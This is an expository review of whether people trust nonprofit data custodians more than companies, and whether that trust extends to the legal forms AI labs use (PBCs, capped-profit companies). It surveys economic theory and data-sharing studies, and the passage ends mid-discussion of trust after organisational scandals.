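# Does trust in nonprofit over for-profit data custodians carry over to AI labs' corporate structures?

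## Data custodians, nonprofits and why legal form could matter for trust

The legal form of an organisation that collects sensitive data can change how people respond to its requests. Suppose an institution developing a diabetes treatment asks a patient to donate a copy of their medical record. Whether the institution is a nonprofit or a company, the record and the purpose are the same, and the patient has no practical way of tracking the file after donating it. For *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2026), Wang, De Viti and colleagues put requests of this kind to 494 people in the United States, randomly assigning each person a nonprofit or a company. Those who read about a nonprofit expected better protection of their privacy.

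A data custodian is an organisation that holds other people's data and decides who may use it, and for what. Examples include hospitals, biobanks, genetic-testing companies and makers of fitness trackers. A custodian's organisational form, or legal type, determines who may take the profits, who has control and what duties the organisation owes. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. A for-profit company may pay its profits to its owners. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company and may do the same, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. In a capped-profit company, investors may earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that goes to a nonprofit.

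Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used these less common forms, partly to show that profit does not control their decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a capped-profit company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC. Trust is what people expect of an organisation, while trustworthiness is whether it behaves that way. The two can differ, as when a patient gives a record to a careless charity but refuses it to a company that would have protected it.

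Whether trust carries over from data custodians to AI labs is therefore three questions. Do people show a nonprofit premium, meaning that they trust an organisation more with their data, or share it more willingly, because it is a nonprofit? Do they extend a similar premium to AI developers? And would the developers deserve it? A yes to one does not settle the others, and surveys of the public cannot answer the last.

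Whether the trust premium for nonprofits carries over to AI labs may depend largely on where it comes from. Economists and legal scholars have mostly explained it as a sensible response to organizations' incentives. Psychologists have an explanation based on a stereotype, which people can apply without reasoning about incentives.

### Buying what you cannot inspect

The economists' explanation goes back to Kenneth Arrow, who asked in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) why the market for medicine differs so much from most other markets. A patient cannot test a treatment before having it. Experience helps little, because few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn from it, and recovery is uncertain even with good care. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about a treatment's likely effects, and both know it.

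Arrow observed that patients would not need to rely on trust if they could buy ideal insurance and in effect pay only for results. Because nobody sells such insurance, patients rely on a general belief in the doctor instead of inspecting the service, and the doctor maintains that belief by not appearing to maximise income. Arrow thought this might explain why so few American hospitals were run for profit, even though a hospital's services are not so different from a hotel's. In 1958 profit-making hospitals had about 3 per cent of beds, private nonprofits had 30 per cent, and government hospitals had the rest. Subsidies might account for the gap by making nonprofit hospitals cheaper, or profit-making in medicine might arouse suspicion among patients and the doctors who refer them.

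In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann built a general theory of nonprofits on this kind of problem, which he called contract failure. Buyers or donors cannot check what they receive, so an ordinary contract does not protect them. In his account, once a buyer has paid, the seller can save money by delivering lower quality than promised, and the buyer cannot prove the shortfall. A sensible buyer foresees this and pays less or stays away. If the seller gives up in advance, by law, the right to keep the savings, it has less reason to cut quality. Buyers can see this, so the seller wins business that would otherwise have gone to someone else or not happened at all.

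Data fit the pattern well. A patient who hands over a medical record cannot see who opens it or check whether the custodian keeps a promise to use it only for diabetes research. If a data broker later buys a copy, the patient may never learn where the broker got it.

Hansmann's theory fits even better because the patient is giving something away. His clearest cases were nonprofits that live on donations, whose donors don't receive the service they pay for and so have even less chance of checking it. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, goes further, arguing that contract failure applies to donors and only confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. In *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1981), Hansmann accepted that the problem is much weaker for customers, who can at least judge some of what they get. About five in six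 private nursing homes were for-profit at the time, so most families evidently did not insist on a nonprofit. But his claim was comparative, and nonprofits did have a real presence in nursing care, day care and summer camps, with almost none in the market for cucumbers or machine screws.

### A small model of misuse

The argument about incentives fits into one inequality. Let V be the gain from misusing data, for instance by selling records. Let s be the share of that gain which the people in control can keep for themselves, p the chance that someone detects the misuse, and L the loss those people suffer if that happens. Misuse pays when

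sV > pL

Suppose V = $10 million, p = 0.1 and L = $20 million, so the expected loss pL is $2 million. An owner who keeps the whole gain (s = 1) weighs $10 million against $2 million and misuses the data. A nonprofit manager who can personally benefit from only a tenth of it (s = 0.1), through a higher salary or a nicer office, weighs $1 million against $2 million and does not misuse the data. With these figures, misuse becomes worthwhile when s exceeds 0.2.

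The non-distribution constraint deters misuse in this example indirectly, by lowering s, which is one of four terms. It contains no rule about privacy, and the manager is no more honest than the owner. If V rises to $30 million, the manager's tenth is worth $3 million and misuse pays again. If instead the chance of detection falls to 0.04, the expected loss drops to $800,000 and misuse also pays. A regulator who caught misuse more than half the time would deter the owner as well, and legal form would no longer matter.

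Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, worked out a fuller version. Their entrepreneur chooses a legal form, collects a price P, and only then chooses the quality q, which no court can verify. Producing that quality costs c(q). Each unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level q* also costs the entrepreneur an amount b, in reputation or in conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm maximises

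P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

and so keeps raising quality until one more unit would cost more than b. The founder of a nonprofit cannot take the surplus P − c(q) as cash. It has to go on perquisites such as longer holidays, free meals or better offices, and a dollar of these is worth only a fraction d of a dollar in the hand. That founder maximises

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

and keeps going until one more unit would cost more than b/d. Because d is less than 1, b/d is larger than b, and as long as each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before, the nonprofit delivers more of it. If perquisites are worth half their price, the nonprofit will pay up to twice as much for its last unit of quality as the for-profit would.

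A selfish founder would accept such terms because customers expect better quality from a nonprofit and pay more up front. The higher price has to make up for taking income as perks, such as holidays and office furniture, instead of cash, and that sacrifice grows with the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Their argument also requires that the founder cannot convert the firm to for-profit status later and take the money then. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States did convert, but the law restricted what happened to the profits. In 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledged some abuses but still judged nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment".

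Their model treats altruism only as concern for the quality the customer gets, which leaves out a complication for data. A manager may instead be devoted to a cause, and may value $10 million of extra research budget almost as much as $10 million in the bank. For that manager, s is close to 1 even though they pocket none of the money, and selling old records to pay for a cure can seem like a good deed.

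*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, argues that the theory is wrong to compare the nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with the owner's. Each compares cheating with not cheating, and the paper argues that both do better by cheating because poor quality saves effort as well as money. A nonprofit manager can't take the profits but still benefits from doing less work. In terms of the inequality, the manager gains from cheating whenever sV exceeds pL, even if the manager's s is a tenth of the owner's.

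The point about effort holds for data custody, since skipping a security review is not theft and the non-distribution constraint does nothing to stop it. The stronger conclusion, that both kinds of organisation will cheat, seems to require that the expected loss from cheating be close to zero. Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives the same result when b is zero, with quality falling to the minimum under either legal form. Legal form matters again once reputation or conscience has some weight. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight they have when outsiders hardly ever see the misuse, which is an empirical question that neither side can settle with algebra.

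Hwang and Lund (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, also see limits to contract failure theory. They ask why nonprofit businesses keep multiplying across so many industries. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a summary of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes Hansmann's theory as elegant but outdated. This challenges the theory as an account of why founders choose the nonprofit form. The form could still restrain the people who run a data custodian, whatever their reasons for adopting it.

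### Do people reason this way?

A telephone poll of New Haven residents provides some early evidence of what people actually conclude about nonprofits, as opposed to what a careful person should conclude. Professor Permut, a critic whom Hansmann was answering in 1981, asked them whether a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly than a for-profit organisation. Forty-two per cent said yes and 12 per cent said no, while 44 per cent did not know or said "not necessarily". A frequent reason among those who said yes was that nonprofits "have nothing to gain or lose", which is close to the theory of contract failure.

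Other answers fit the theory less well. A clear majority thought that Yale University, the city's most famous nonprofit, was for-profit. Only 28 per cent said they would care whether a nursing home was nonprofit, and 55 per cent said they would not. Hansmann replied that most of these people had never had to choose between such institutions, and that a university's legal form matters mainly to its donors. He pointed instead to James Newton's survey of 119 people who were using child care, of whom only 8 per cent could not say what kind of provider they had. Hansmann admitted that some of the rest may have been wrong. Newton also found that 55 per cent of those with an opinion thought it hard for parents to judge the quality of care.

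If Hansmann was right about this, legal form matters to people who know what it is when they make their choice, which is a demanding condition. Schlesinger, Mitchell and Gray (2004), in *Restoring Public Legitimacy to the Nonprofit Sector*, blamed the sector's declining legitimacy in the United States on the public's poor understanding of nonprofit enterprise. People who have never heard of the non-distribution constraint can hardly be reassured by it, at least in the way Glaeser and Shleifer describe.

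### Warm nonprofits and competent companies

Such a person may still prefer the nonprofit. Arrow's argument was partly psychological. He thought open bargaining for profit was logically compatible with trust between doctor and patient, but that people would not experience it that way. He wrote, "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations." On this view, the label itself affects trust, even if people never think about who keeps the surplus.

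People tend to judge one another on warmth (kindness, honesty and good intentions) and competence (the ability to carry out those intentions). Stereotypes often portray a group as high in one and low in the other. Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010) tested whether people judge organisations in the same way in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*.

In their first experiment, 127 people at Stanford University saw a web page for a laptop bag sold by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Half saw the address mozilla.org at the top, and half saw an otherwise identical page with mozilla.com. Participants then rated Mozilla on 40 traits. The ratings for warm, kind and generous made up the warmth score, and those for competent, effective and efficient made up the competence score. A follow-up with 123 people replaced the web addresses with the words "nonprofit" and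 "for-profit" and produced the same pattern, with somewhat smaller differences in warmth.

In the second experiment, 125 people at Stanford saw an online shop called World of Good with an endorsement from either the Wall Street Journal or the less prestigious Detroit Free Press. In the third, 154 people from across the country saw gDitty, a device that tracks its user's physical activity. Half of them had just seen an advertisement for magazines about money, which the researchers expected to make them think about competence. The scores below are averages on seven-point scales. In the second and third experiments, each warmth score covers everyone who saw a given address.

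| Experiment | Warmth, .org / .com | Competence, .org / .com | Willingness to buy, .org / .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 4.22 / 3.64 | 5.29 / 5.64 | not reported |
| World of Good, Detroit Free Press | 4.88 / 4.31 | 4.44 / 5.29 | 4.08 / 4.96 |
| World of Good, Wall Street Journal | 4.88 / 4.31 | 5.04 / 4.69 | 4.75 / 3.92 |
| gDitty, no money advertisement | 4.68 / 4.24 | 3.91 / 5.03 | 3.17 / 4.78 |
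| gDitty, money advertisement | 4.68 / 4.24 | 4.92 / 4.48 | 4.33 / 4.12 |

A nonprofit web address made an organisation seem warmer in every experiment, but it also made the organisation seem less competent unless people had another reason to find it credible. In the World of Good experiment, perceived competence predicted willingness to buy a bag, and perceived warmth did not. With an endorsement from the Wall Street Journal, the nonprofit overtook the company in willingness to buy. Aaker and colleagues wrote to the same people a month later, and among the roughly half who replied, preferences had held.

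One result of the Mozilla experiment is evidence against the incentive explanation. People who saw mozilla.org rated Mozilla as warmer than people who saw mozilla.com did, even though they generally did not believe it was a nonprofit. They rated their agreement that it was for-profit at 4.95 out of 7 and their agreement that it was a nonprofit at only 2.94. Their warmth ratings seem to reflect the image that ".org" calls to mind more than an inference from a ban on paying out profits. This result is not conclusive, because people who saw mozilla.com believed more strongly that Mozilla was for-profit (5.69), and a small difference in belief might produce a small difference in warmth.

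The experiments have weaknesses as evidence about data. The groups were small, two of the three main samples came from one university, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. Other laboratories have often failed to reproduce the effects of priming people with thoughts of money, so the last row of the table deserves the least weight. The main weakness is that nobody asked participants whether they would trust these organisations with anything private. The gDitty result is suggestive, because the device records what its owner's body does all day, and people who had not seen the money advertisement were much keener to buy it from the company. But they were thinking about a purchase and may not have considered the data at all.

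The stereotype and the incentive argument can both be true, even of the same person. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that when customers cannot tell how much a founder cares about quality, choosing the nonprofit form may signal that the founder does, because founders who care more about money would find it too costly. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* disputes this, arguing that a dishonest and inefficient founder gives up even less by adopting the form. If the signal is useful, then "nonprofits are warm" is a crude summary of something true, and people can rely on it without working through the incentives themselves.

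### What the two explanations imply for an AI lab

If contract failure produces the premium, trust in an AI lab should depend on what its legal form forbids. A true nonprofit should get the most trust. A PBC should get little more than an ordinary company, because it may pay out everything it earns, so s is unchanged. The directors' duty to weigh a public benefit could increase L, but only if someone can enforce it. A capped-profit company should fall in between, depending on the cap. An investor who puts in $10 million with a tenfold cap keeps all returns up to $100 million, and until then has the same reasons as any other shareholder to want more. Trust should also fall as the sums at stake grow, and fall sharply if people learn that the lab can change its form.

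Ranking the forms by stereotype gives a different order. "Public benefit corporation" (PBC) sounds warm, but the form lets owners take all the profits. "Capped-profit" restricts owners more, but its name includes "profit," the word Arrow thought undercut trust. People who respond to labels could easily prefer the PBC, even though the capped-profit company should appeal more to anyone who looks at incentives, at least where the cap is low enough to bind.

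The stereotype also makes the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what people want from the lab. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about a medical problem may care mostly about good intentions, which should favor a nonprofit. A hospital choosing software to read its scans wants competence, and so does anyone worried that a lab might lose control of a dangerous system or let thieves copy it. For them, a reputation for kindness without competence could count against a nonprofit.

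An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some people only the name of a lab's legal form and telling others exactly who may take the profits. If contract failure is right, learning who may take the profits should change people's trust, raising it for a nonprofit and perhaps lowering it for a PBC. If people are applying a stereotype, the name alone should produce most of the effect.

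## Whether people share data more readily with nonprofits

People are generally less willing to give their data to a company than to a university, a hospital or a public agency. In *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*, Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues (2024) reviewed 116 studies covering 228,501 people. They listed the type of recipient, the kind of data and the consent arrangements among the things that influence willingness to share health data. The pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that people expect better privacy from a nonprofit, but it could have little to do with legal form, because universities and public agencies differ from companies in many ways besides who may take the profits.

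### Public bodies and universities against companies

The gap looks widest when researchers ask people about it directly. Hirst, Stoffel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,534 people in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2020 for *Understanding Public Attitudes and Willingness to Share Commercial Data for Health Research*. They asked about data that businesses collect on their customers, such as loyalty-card purchases and internet searches. About 61 per cent would share such data with the government for health research, and the same proportion would share it with an academic institution, but only 43 per cent would share it with a private organisation. The difference by age was even larger, with 58 per cent of people in their thirties willing to share with a private organisation, compared with 30 per cent of people in their sixties.

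Kühnel and Wilke (2025), in *Health data sharing in Germany*, reported a similar gap from telephone interviews with 1,004 people in December 2023. When the purpose was medical research and the data were anonymous, 43 per cent would share with public research institutions and 29 per cent with private ones. Two-thirds would refuse technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple. Health insurers were the most accepted recipient, at 57 per cent. Most Germans belong to statutory insurance funds, which are public bodies, so this result is compatible with a preference for public ownership. But insurers also already hold much of their members' health data, and people may see little extra risk in sharing more.

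*Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* (Grande, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to estimate how much each one affects people's ratings. The experiment combined nine types of information, three users, three uses and four diseases into 324 scenarios. Each of 3,543 US adults rated 15 randomly drawn scenarios on a five-point scale of willingness to share. Compared with scenarios involving a university hospital, average ratings were 0.19 points lower for a pharmaceutical company and 0.23 points lower for a digital technology company. Replacing health records with bank and credit-card data lowered ratings by 0.56 points.

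Grande and colleagues calculated that the user of the data accounted for 17.3 per cent of the decision and the type of information for 59.1 per cent. They calculated each weight by dividing the difference between the best-liked and worst-liked versions of a feature by the sum of the differences for all four features. The difference was 0.78 points for the type of information, between data on walking (best liked) and financial data (worst liked), and 0.23 points for the user.

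The weights therefore depend on which options the researchers included. Without financial data, the distance for information would shrink to 0.50 points. By the same arithmetic, its weight would fall to just under half and the user's would rise to about 22 per cent. Including a data broker among the users would probably have raised the user's weight further. Type of information would still have the largest weight, but the 17.3 per cent figure would not hold for a different set of scenarios.

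Ratings also varied much more between people than between users of the data. In all, 337 participants refused every scenario they saw. Grande and colleagues sorted the others statistically into averse, uncertain and agreeable groups, which rated sharing health records with a university hospital for cancer research at about 2.0, 3.3 and 4.3 respectively. When the user was a technology company, ratings were 0.32 points lower in the uncertain group, 0.20 lower in the averse group and 0.07 lower in the agreeable group. The user's identity seems to matter most to people who are undecided about sharing.

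### Why these gaps do not isolate nonprofit status

To test the effect of nonprofit status alone, researchers would have to describe two organisations that differ only in who may take the surplus, such as a nonprofit hospital and a for-profit hospital asking for the same record. A university hospital and a technology company differ in many other ways. The hospital treats patients, handles medical records every day and employs professionals with a duty of confidentiality. The technology company may be better at computer security, but people have less reason to think it needs their medical history.

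Another difference is purpose, because someone who hears that a company wants data for research may suspect that it also wants to advertise or set prices. Grande and colleagues varied the stated use separately from the user, so the stated use cannot explain why technology companies scored lower. Readers could still have imagined an unstated use. Hirst and colleagues named the same purpose for every recipient, as did Kühnel and Wilke, but neither team could control what respondents believed about it.

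Findings about publicly owned custodians are also hard to apply to nonprofits. A government agency has no shareholders, but it answers to elected politicians and has legal powers that no charity has. People may trust it for its accountability or fear it for its powers, and neither reaction would carry over to a nonprofit.

The word "private" is just as broad, since it also covers charities. The Max Planck Society, one of Germany's best-known research bodies, is a registered association under private law and pays nobody a profit, although most of its money comes from the state. A German asked about "private research institutions" could have thought of something like it, or of a drug company's laboratory. If many respondents had charities in mind, the surveys understate how much people distrust profit. If they were thinking mainly about public accountability, the surveys measure views about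 that rather than about profit.

### Experiments that vary who holds the data

In *To consent, or not to consent?*, Belle, Cantarelli and Battaglio (2021) compared public and private entities in a randomised experiment in spring 2020, some weeks after Italy went into lockdown against Covid-19. They asked each of 1,500 Italians a single question about how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to let an entity use their personal data for analyses that protect public health in a health emergency. The average was 55.0 for a public entity and 49.3 for a private one. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the 5.7-point gap is less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

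Belle and colleagues also varied how long the entity could use the data. A time limit raised the average by 5.8 points, about equally for public and private entities. On these figures, a private custodian with a time limit would do about as well as a public one without one.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap arose because different kinds of people answered about each entity, but it does not show what people took "public" to mean. Belle and colleagues cite a British experiment in which people were more willing to install a contact-tracing app if the National Health Service kept the central database than if "the Government" did. Neither body has owners who could profit, so something other than profit must explain that preference.

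Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021), in *The Social Dilemma of Big Data*, came closer to testing the role of profit. They recruited 1,696 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and asked them to imagine donating personal data to a database. The data would be used for a digital assistant that helped its users live more healthily or pollute less. Participants could earn bonuses only through side tasks.

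One of two randomly assigned groups then divided 100 points among three databases that were identical except for who ran them. On average, participants gave 33.8 points to a federal agency, 33.1 to an Ivy League university and 29.5 to a large technology company. The published averages add up to 96.4 rather than 100. The company received roughly four points less than the 33.3 it would have received in an equal split. The gap was clearer for the environmental assistant than for the health assistant, where the difference between the company and the university fell just short of statistical significance.

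Hillebrand and Hornuf's participants considered the technology company the most skilled of the three organisations at building such an assistant, but also the least trustworthy and the most interested in profit. Participants who thought it trustworthy and less interested in profit gave it more points, but those who thought it skilled did not.

In Aaker and colleagues' online shop, by contrast, competence was the deciding factor. The two results may be compatible, because a buyer needs a product that works, while a donor has to rely on what happens afterwards, as in Hansmann's theory. Still, Hillebrand and Hornuf's evidence on profit is a correlation between opinions, and people who dislike technology companies for some other reason might also call them greedy.

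Ivy League universities are private nonprofits, so legally this experiment does compare a nonprofit with a for-profit company. Few participants probably saw it that way, since most people in the New Haven poll thought even Yale was a for-profit organisation. Hillebrand and Hornuf's participants did regard the university as less interested in profit than the technology company, but they may have been thinking of what universities do, or of prestige, without knowing what the law forbids nonprofits to do.

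### When only the operator's label changes

*Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization*, by Lassak, Püschel and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment that varied organisational form more directly. The researchers described a fictional data trustee, Dawi, to 714 people in Germany and 1,036 in the United States. Data trustees are intermediaries that hold people's data and give third parties access under agreed rules. Each person read two descriptions and rated how likely they would be to use the service, from 1 to 7. Each description was randomly assigned to introduce "the government agency Dawi", "the company Dawi" or "the NGO Dawi". Seven other features also varied, including who would receive the data, whether the data were anonymous and whether people would get paid.

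Lassak and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of four kinds of data (medical, car, online and smart-device) in the United States and Germany, eight in all. The operator made no significant difference in any of them. In the published coefficients, the NGO did better than the company in six regressions, the same in one and slightly worse in one, with an average advantage of about 0.05. In the same units, payment for medical data had an effect of 0.29 in the United States and 0.39 in Germany.

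Later in the survey, the same people did express preferences when the researchers asked directly how different operators would affect their opinion of a trustee. Among Americans, 48 per cent said a nonprofit operator would count in a trustee's favour and 24 per cent said against. For a business, the figures were 37 and 34 per cent. Germans were less favourable to nonprofits (37 per cent for, 28 against) and much less favourable to businesses (19 for, 52 against). But when people explained their ratings of Dawi in their own words, only about 1 per cent of the comments in Germany, and half that in the United States, were about the operator.

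Lassak and colleagues reasonably conclude that the operator plays a secondary role in people's decisions, but their experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for nonprofits. The operator's form was a word or two in a description full of other conditions, and some readers may have passed over it. Each regression used between 288 and 430 ratings divided among three operators, or roughly 100 to 140 for each. "NGO" may not bring "nonprofit" to everyone's mind. The experiment also measured willingness to use a service, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the privacy that people expect from one. Willingness depends on much besides expected privacy, so a label could improve those expectations without changing many decisions.

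Who received the data mattered somewhat more than who operated the trustee. Giving medical records to law enforcement instead of research institutions reduced Germans' willingness by 0.41. Opening the data to "everyone" reduced it by 0.35 for online data in Germany and by 0.27 for medical data in the United States. When companies could use the data alongside research institutions, the estimate was negative in seven of the eight regressions but never statistically significant. People seem to have cared more about who might receive their data than about who looked after it, which is a problem for any custodian that hopes to win trust through its legal form.

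### Selling posts and donating chats

Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, also found that the type of buyer had no significant effect. They offered 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter, a chance to sell an archive of their data on an online marketplace. Some participants read that the buyers were university researchers, and others read that the buyers were small or medium-sized companies.

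To discourage bluffing, Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants that a sale would go ahead only if their asking price was below a randomly drawn one and enough buyers would pay it. Under such a rule, asking for more than the data are worth to you mainly risks losing a sale you would have wanted. Participants learned only at the end that they would not have to hand over any data.

Participants were 5.5 percentage points more willing to sell their data to researchers than to companies (standard error 3.2 points, 95 per cent confidence interval about −1 to 12). The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is compatible with a sizeable gap as well as with none. Participants also read that all the researchers had ethics approval for their work, which gave researchers an advantage unrelated to profit. In a companion experiment with another 1,250 users, offering a dollar or less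 raised willingness by 12 to 25 points compared with asking for a free donation, so for many people a small payment outweighed any doubts about the buyer.

The reasons people gave suggest that they do care who gets their data. Among those unwilling to sell, the most common reason, given by 66 per cent, was wanting to know who would use the data. The labels "university researchers" and "private companies" may have been too vague to satisfy them.

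*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) reports an experiment on donating data for AI training. In it, 205 Swiss residents questioned a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to improve an open-source model. Overall, 91.7 per cent agreed. Some participants saw a label summarising how the project handled data, some could use a dashboard to set conditions, and others had both or neither. The donation rate did not differ detectably between these groups, but 90 per cent of those with neither the label nor the dashboard agreed, which left little room for an increase.

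Everyone in this experiment had the same recipient, a Swiss academic project with no commercial interest. The high donation rate therefore doesn't show that people share data more readily with nonprofits, because no one was asked to donate to a company. The sample was also probably inclined to donate. About half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and 79 of the 291 people who started did not finish. The donation was simulated, although participants did not know that when they decided.

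The settings people chose on the dashboard are more informative. Of the 102 people who had a dashboard, 67.6 per cent allowed academic research only, and 59.8 per cent wanted the project to delete their data once it had served the research purpose. Most people therefore restricted how their data could be used, ruling out commercial purposes. A nonprofit would break that restriction if it licensed the conversations to an advertiser, but a company that used them only for academic research arguably would not.

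### Goodwill without confidence in security

*Fewer Than 50% of People Trust Nonprofits to Protect Their Data* reports two 2025 US surveys by the Johnson Center, a research centre on philanthropy. Doebler and Williams had expected nonprofits to have an advantage in collecting personal data but did not find one. The Johnson Center asked how confident people were that various organisations could keep their household's data safe from breaches and unauthorised access. For regional nonprofits, 31 per cent were confident, compared with 33 per cent for local small businesses and 26 per cent for local government. Grant-making organisations got 27 per cent, close to the federal government's 25. Healthcare professionals did better than every type of nonprofit listed.

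Doebler and Williams contrast these figures with a survey by Independent Sector and Edelman in which 57 per cent of Americans had high trust in nonprofits to "do the right thing". The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their percentages means little. The ranking within the Johnson Center's own survey is better evidence, and nonprofits had no clear lead over small businesses in it.

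Give.org, which evaluates charities, got a result more favourable to charities by asking people to compare them directly with businesses. It surveyed more than 2,200 American adults in December 2024 for its *Donor Trust Report 2025*. Of these, 48.1 per cent trusted charities more to keep their information private and secure, 23.0 per cent trusted businesses more, and the rest were unsure. But when the same people imagined giving to a charity for the first time, 62.0 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that it might pass on their contact details, and 68.8 per cent that someone might hack or steal their information.

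These answers are consistent, because people can trust charities more than businesses without trusting them very much. Someone who thinks a leak is 40 per cent likely at a business and 30 per cent likely at a charity will prefer the charity and still worry about one.

Goodwill and security also require different qualities, since doing the right thing is largely a matter of intentions, while keeping out hackers takes skill, money and attention. Lassak and colleagues found both kinds of doubt in people's comments about Dawi. Some suspected it of bad intentions, some thought it honest but unable to protect the data, and others believed that no technology could protect it. The non-distribution constraint offers some reassurance about intentions, but it does not fund a security team, and a small charity may have none. Aaker and colleagues' stereotype of the warm but less competent nonprofit would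 produce the same split between goodwill and security.

Part of the confusion may come from the wording. Only 56.1 per cent of Give.org's respondents said they understood the term "data security". Of those, about half defined it as protection against unauthorised access, use or disclosure, and 31.1 per cent thought it meant not sharing information with other organisations. A question about whether charities keep data "private and secure" therefore combines judgments about whether they sell donor lists and whether they prevent unauthorised access.

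The distinction matters after a breach, when a charity could lose many donations whatever its intentions. If hackers stole data from a charity they supported, 27.8 per cent of Give.org's respondents said they would stop giving, and another 52.0 per cent said they would hold off.

### The size of the gap depends on how researchers look for it

The British and German respondents considered several recipients and favoured public ones over private ones by 14 to 18 percentage points. In the experiments by Belle and colleagues, Hillebrand and Hornuf, and Alizadeh and Gilardi, companies or private entities trailed by about four to six points, though the difference Alizadeh and Gilardi found could be due to chance. When Lassak and colleagues changed only a trustee's label from company to NGO, it made almost no difference. The studies' outcomes, countries and kinds of data differ too much for an exact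 comparison. But in a single sitting, Lassak and colleagues' participants showed clear preferences when asked about operators and hardly any when they rated a whole service, so the method probably accounts for some of the difference between the studies' results.

A respondent who hears "government, university, private company" in a row can see what the researcher is comparing and may state a principle they seldom apply. Outside surveys, people usually deal with one custodian at a time, and its legal form is one detail among many. The smaller figures are therefore a better guide to what people would do.

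Hillebrand and Hornuf found a link between points and perceived profit-seeking, which suggests that people are reluctant to trust companies partly because of profit. The link does not show that people respond to nonprofit status itself, and Lassak and colleagues' randomised label gives little sign that people do so when deciding whether to use a service.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
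|---|---|---|---|
| Hirst and colleagues | Government or academic institution against private organisation, UK | Would share commercial data for health research | 61% for each against 43% |
| Kühnel and Wilke | Public against private research institutions, Germany | Would share anonymous health data | 43% against 29% |
| Grande and colleagues | University hospital against pharmaceutical or technology company, US | Willingness to share, 1–5 | Companies 0.19 and 0.23 points lower |
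| Belle and colleagues | Public against private entity, Italy | Likelihood of granting access, 0–100 | 55.0 against 49.3 |
| Hillebrand and Hornuf | University, federal agency and technology company, US | Division of 100 points | 33.1, 33.8 and 29.5 |
| Lassak and colleagues | Government, company or NGO as trustee, Germany and US | Likelihood of using the service, 1–7 | No significant difference in eight regressions |
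| Alizadeh and Gilardi | University researchers against companies as buyers, US | Willing to sell X data | 5.5 points higher for researchers, not significant |
| Wildemann and Ambach | Label and dashboard, with one academic recipient, Switzerland | Agreed to donate chatbot conversations | 91.7% overall, no significant difference |
| Doebler and Williams | Regional nonprofits against local small businesses, US | Confident that data are secure | 31% against 33% |
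| *Donor Trust Report 2025* | Charities against businesses, US | Trusted more to keep data private and secure | 48.1% against 23.0% |

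## What happens to trust when a nonprofit breaks its promise or turns commercial

People who trust a nonprofit more than a company expect it to behave better, so its misconduct should disappoint them more. They might instead forgive the nonprofit faster, because they already think well of it. *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) tested these two predictions against each other.

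The first prediction, the moral disillusionment hypothesis, is that the same offence surprises people more when a nonprofit commits it, so the nonprofit loses more trust. The rival moral insurance hypothesis is that an organisation's past good deeds help protect trust in it after a scandal. Some research on companies supports the insurance hypothesis, finding that firms known for good works sometimes lose less market value after bad news. But a company's good deeds may impress people because they are unexpected, in which case a charity would not get the same protection.

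### How far trust falls after wrongdoing

Hornsey and colleagues ran three experiments in the United States with an invented online fashion shop, GlobalDress, which they presented as real. Some participants read that it was an ordinary retailer and others that it was a nonprofit. In the fraud experiment, the nonprofit gave a garment to someone in need for each one it sold, and in the other two it gave all its profits to charity. Participants rated their trust in the shop from 1 to 7, read about a scandal and rated it again. The table's last two columns show roughly how much of the variation in trust the type of organisation explained.

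| Scandal | Participants | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive stole $50,000 | 330 | 18% | 0% |
| Directors paid for sex in developing countries | 539 | 14% | 1% |
| Supplier abused workers and employed children | 503 | 24% | 1% |

In the experiment about the supplier, average trust fell from 6.01 to 2.64 for the nonprofit and from 5.06 to 2.36 for the company. The nonprofit's larger fall, 3.37 points compared with 2.70, shrank its lead from 0.95 points to 0.28. The moral insurance hypothesis predicts a smaller fall for the nonprofit, but none of the experiments found one.

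Part of the nonprofit's extra fall in trust may come from the rating scale. If a scandal is bad enough to bring almost any organisation near the bottom of a seven-point scale, the one that started highest has to fall furthest. Hornsey and colleagues do have evidence that surprise also played a part. People found the nonprofit's behaviour more surprising than the company's (5.78 against 4.31 out of 7 in the supplier experiment), and those who were more surprised lost more trust. But they measured surprise only after the scandal, so this evidence is correlational.

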